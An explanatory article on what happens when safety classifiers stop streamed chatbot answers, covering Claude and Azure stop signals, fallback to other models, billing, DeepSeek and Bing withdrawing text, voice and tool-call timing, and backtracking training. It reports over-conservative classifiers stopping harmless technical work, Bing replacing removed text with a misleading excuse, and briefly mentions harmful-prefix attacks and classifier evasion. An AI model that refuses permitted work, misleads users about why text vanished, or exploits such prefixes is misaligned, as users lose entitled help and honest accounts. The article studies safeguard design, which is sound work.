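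| Stopped partway through a streamed answer | Status 200, partial text, stop reason "refusal" | Status 200, partial text, finish reason "content_filter" |
| Where the software finds the category | In the details of the stop | In the filter results |

Error monitoring will therefore detect blocked prompts on Azure but miss blocked answers, just as it misses Anthropic's stops. Azure also lets an application request several answers to one prompt and gives each its own finish reason. The filter can block one answer while the others are complete, so the application has to check each answer separately.

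Microsoft says the next step depends on the application and leaves it to the developer. Its guide recommends checking the finish reason of each answer and deciding in advance how to handle filtered prompts.

### Having another model answer

When a Claude model refuses a request, another Claude model can often answer it. Anthropic's servers can retry the request automatically, a feature called server-side fallback. The developer either names up to three fallback models or accepts Anthropic's recommendation, which depends on the category of the refusal. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as permitted fallback models.

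Anthropic reasons that fallback does not bypass the safeguard, because it sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do, so a question that is too risky for a very capable model may be acceptable for a weaker one. Fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) describe that model's checks as deliberately conservative and acknowledge that they sometimes stop harmless technical work. Some refusals still stand, because Anthropic recommends against fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and the fallback models can refuse too.

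What happens to the partial text depends on the setup:

| Setup | Partial text |
|---|---|
| Streaming without fallback | The developer should treat it as incomplete and discard it |
| Streaming with server-side fallback | It stays, and the second model continues from it |
| No streaming, with server-side fallback | The response leaves it out, and the second model starts again |

When an answer is streamed, a marker in the data shows where one model's text ends and the other's begins. The user sees one continuous answer unless the application displays the marker. This works well for the router question because the user keeps the 120 words and a second model finishes the explanation.

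If the classifier was right, the result may be worse, because the user keeps any harmful text that has already arrived and the second model receives it as the beginning of its own answer. The attacks on Llama models mentioned earlier show that a harmful beginning can lead a model to produce harmful output despite its safety training. A developer who is more worried about this than about delay can turn off streaming, so the second model never receives the flagged text.

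A stop can also affect later answers. After a fallback, Anthropic stores a record of which model answered for about an hour, and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model if they also have fallback turned on. This avoids paying for a refusal on every turn, but a single false alarm can move the rest of a conversation to an older model. The later answers contain no handover marker because no model refused those requests, although each response still lists the model that wrote it.

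Researchers also need to know which model answered, or they may credit one model with another's results. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, records which model gave each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. Inspect also reports Claude's refusals as "content_filter", the same term Azure uses.

Anthropic's documentation on these handovers has changed quickly. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues wrote that a fallback was invisible and produced no marker if it happened before any text was streamed. By November, Anthropic described a marker at the start of such an answer.

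### Who pays for a stopped answer

The developer pays for most interrupted answers. If a classifier stops a Claude answer midway, Anthropic charges for the prompt and the text already sent. If another model takes over, Anthropic charges for that attempt as well. Microsoft also charges for the prompt and all text generated before the filter stopped the answer, which in Azure's default mode may include a chunk that the user never received.

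When a classifier stops a request before the model writes any text, whether Anthropic charges for it depends on the category. Anthropic bills for early refusals over biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction, which it says have few false alarms. The charge is meant to make large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards more expensive. Anthropic doesn't bill for early refusals in the cyber or general category, so a developer whose harmless security question is wrongly refused at this stage doesn't pay for it. In June 2026, according to Bricken and colleagues, no early refusal was billable.

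Switching models can also make the conversation more expensive to process. Anthropic caches the computation for text it has already processed, but each model needs its own cache. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing text to the cache costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long the text stays there, and reading it back costs 10% of the normal price. Writing a 20,000-token conversation to the fallback model's cache therefore costs at least as much as 25,000 normal input tokens, while reading it back costs as much as 2,000.

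A "fallback credit" removes the difference by charging for the conversation as if the second model had handled it from the start. Server-side fallback applies the credit automatically, but developers who write their own retry must return a code from the refusal within five minutes to receive it. Even with the credit, a developer whose harmless answer is stopped midway pays for both the abandoned text and the second attempt.

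### Answers that vanished

News reports have documented several chatbots that withdrew text while users were reading it. In January 2025, reporters saw this repeatedly in the app and website of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The Fortune article *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) describes DeepSeek's response to a question about Tiananmen Square. The chatbot started typing information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

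In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, Li (2025) tested DeepSeek's chatbot in Chinese and English for the German broadcaster DW. In English, a 662-word answer about whether Taiwan is a sovereign state disappeared seconds after the chatbot finished it. A 677-word answer about camps in Xinjiang disappeared after two seconds, and Li advised readers to save their answers quickly.

A few words could be enough to trigger a withdrawal. In NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time*, the chatbot greeted a user's "Taiwanese friend" and then replaced the greeting with an apology. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a request for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the entire answer vanished when the chatbot began to write "Liu", for the dissident Liu Xiaobo.

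These reports establish what users saw, but the mechanism has to be inferred. A language model can't remove text from a screen, so the application must contain code that does. It is less clear what triggers that code. The Nobel example is consistent with a filter that looks for names as they arrive. The answer about Taiwan vanished only after it was complete, so the application may have checked the full text, or run a parallel check that had fallen behind.

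Meyer also ran a small version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, on a laptop. The online chatbot had withdrawn its answers to questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, but the small version answered those questions. This suggests that the online service has an extra filter, but the evidence is limited because the small version was a different model, trained to reproduce some of what R1 had learned.

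*R1dacted* (2025) reports that the full, downloadable R1 model also censors political content, even when people run it privately. DeepSeek therefore probably trained the model to refuse and also had the application remove answers. This explanation fits Li's comparison, in which the chatbot mostly refused or repeated official positions in Chinese, but often wrote detailed answers in English that then disappeared.

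*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's technical description of R1 leaves open whether any filter acts between the model's reasoning and its final answer. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) cite Chinese law, which requires such services to censor, as one reason for the filtering. The withdrawn text was political rather than dangerous in the sense used for most safety classifiers, but the same removal method would work for either.

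Microsoft's Bing chatbot withdrew an answer in a similar way in February 2023. In a conversation published by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, which then vanished and was replaced by a message saying that the chatbot didn't know enough to discuss the subject. Roose inferred from what he saw that a safety filter had removed the list, and he was probably right. The message was misleading, since the chatbot had just discussed the subject at length.

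In December 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it should have written "David Mayer", without withdrawing the text it had already shown. OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, which confirmed that a separate tool had stopped the answers but didn't explain why the name was on its list. Some observers suspected privacy requests, because several other blocked names belonged to people who had complained about false statements by ChatGPT or had a connection to privacy law.

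### What removal cannot undo

A user can still remember an answer after it is removed. If the 677-word answer about Xinjiang streamed at 25 tokens a second, it took about 36 seconds to write and stayed on the screen for two more. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would have read about 150 words before it disappeared, and a screenshot would preserve the rest. Copies may also remain in the application's logs, on other servers that handled the stream, and in any program that was reading it.

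An application can't take back speech that a user has heard, but a voice product has more time to prevent harm. A generator that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 37 words a second, while a synthetic voice speaks only two or three. After one second of speech, about 14 more seconds may be queued. If a classifier flags any of it, the application can discard that part before the user hears it.

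OpenAI's guidance for voice agents relies on this gap. The company's software checks the transcript every 100 characters by default and cuts off the response if a check fails. At normal speaking speed, 100 characters take about seven seconds to say, so a fast check will often finish before the flagged words are heard. If the check finishes later, the application can only interrupt and speak a correction.

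Actions, such as sending an email through a tool call, can be much harder to reverse than words. With Anthropic's API, the application runs its own tools only when an answer ends with the stop reason "tool_use". If a classifier ends the answer first, the stop reason is "refusal", so an application that checks the stop reason won't send the email. An application that acts on each piece of a tool call as it arrives loses this protection. Bricken and colleagues warn that software can't read a tool call that breaks off partway, so the pieces may also be unusable.

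Other tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers while the model is still answering, so they may have finished before a classifier flags the answer. According to Anthropic, retrying from the beginning runs and bills these tools again, while continuing from the partial answer does not. Repeating a search costs only a little money, but repeating a tool call that places an order could lead to a second delivery. An agent may also have completed several steps before a classifier stops the next one.

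OpenAI's guide to its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building such systems, warns about a similar problem with checks on the user's request. By default, these checks run alongside the agent, so it may already have used tools when a check fails. A blocking mode makes the agent wait until the check has passed. Operators can also stream text immediately and make only hard-to-reverse actions wait for the check.

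### Generators that abandon a bad start

A generator can also learn to withdraw its own text. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a special token that means "discard everything so far". Their training examples contain an unsafe beginning, followed by this token and a safe answer. Training teaches the model to reset after an unsafe beginning, but not to write one. In their tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, with no loss of helpfulness.

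This method needs no second model, because the generator computes the reset token's probability along with every other token's. But unlike a separate classifier, the method depends on the generator to detect its own mistakes.

The reset also does not clear the user's screen. If the application has already displayed the bad start, it needs the same code to remove it as when a classifier raises an alarm. If the application buffers text before displaying it, the generator may reset before the user sees anything.

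Resets would also make a harmful beginning a weaker sign of a harmful ending if the generator often abandons such beginnings. A classifier trained on generators that don't reset could therefore stop answers that the generator was about to correct, and would need new training data from the generator that resets.

*Backtracking for Safety*, a later paper by Sel and colleagues (2025), lets a model return to an earlier point in the answer instead of starting again. This suits a long, useful answer with one toxic passage, because most of the text can stay. The application then needs the exact point from which to delete text.

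### Erasing the text or marking it as incomplete

Erasure protects users most when a few words can do serious damage, such as another person's address or encouragement to self-harm. It may come too late for the first reader, but it keeps the text out of saved conversations, where someone could read it later. Erasure often helps less with instructions that need many steps. In Anthropic's test of blocked answers, the text before the cut was rarely harmful by the test's standard, so leaving most of the fragments visible would have revealed little.

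False alarms are a strong argument against erasing every stopped answer. When harm is rare, most of the answers that even a good classifier stops are harmless, so erasing them all takes useful text from many people to hide a much smaller number of harmful fragments.

But harmless text can become misleading when it stops early. An answer about a medicine might give the usual dose and break off before the daily maximum. A script might include the command that deletes old files but end before the line that makes a backup. An application that leaves such text on the screen has to mark it clearly as incomplete, and it should not offer to run an unfinished script.

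Leaving the fragment visible also lets the user judge whether the check made a mistake. An unexplained deletion removes that evidence, and a false excuse such as Bing's gives the user reason to distrust later messages. A better notice would read "An automatic check stopped this answer. It is incomplete, and the check may have been wrong", with a button for reporting an error. Naming the category in the notice could help attackers find wording that avoids the classifier. But erasing the text does not hide the stopping point from them, because they can watch the answer stream.

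The press reports don't show how most people react to these choices, since many of the reporters were testing for censorship. A sensible default is still to leave the fragment visible with a clear notice, and to erase it only in categories where even a short passage can hurt someone. In less certain cases, the application could hide the text while a slower check reviews it, then restore it if the alarm was false. The answer to the router question would then disappear only briefly, and the generator could finish its explanation.
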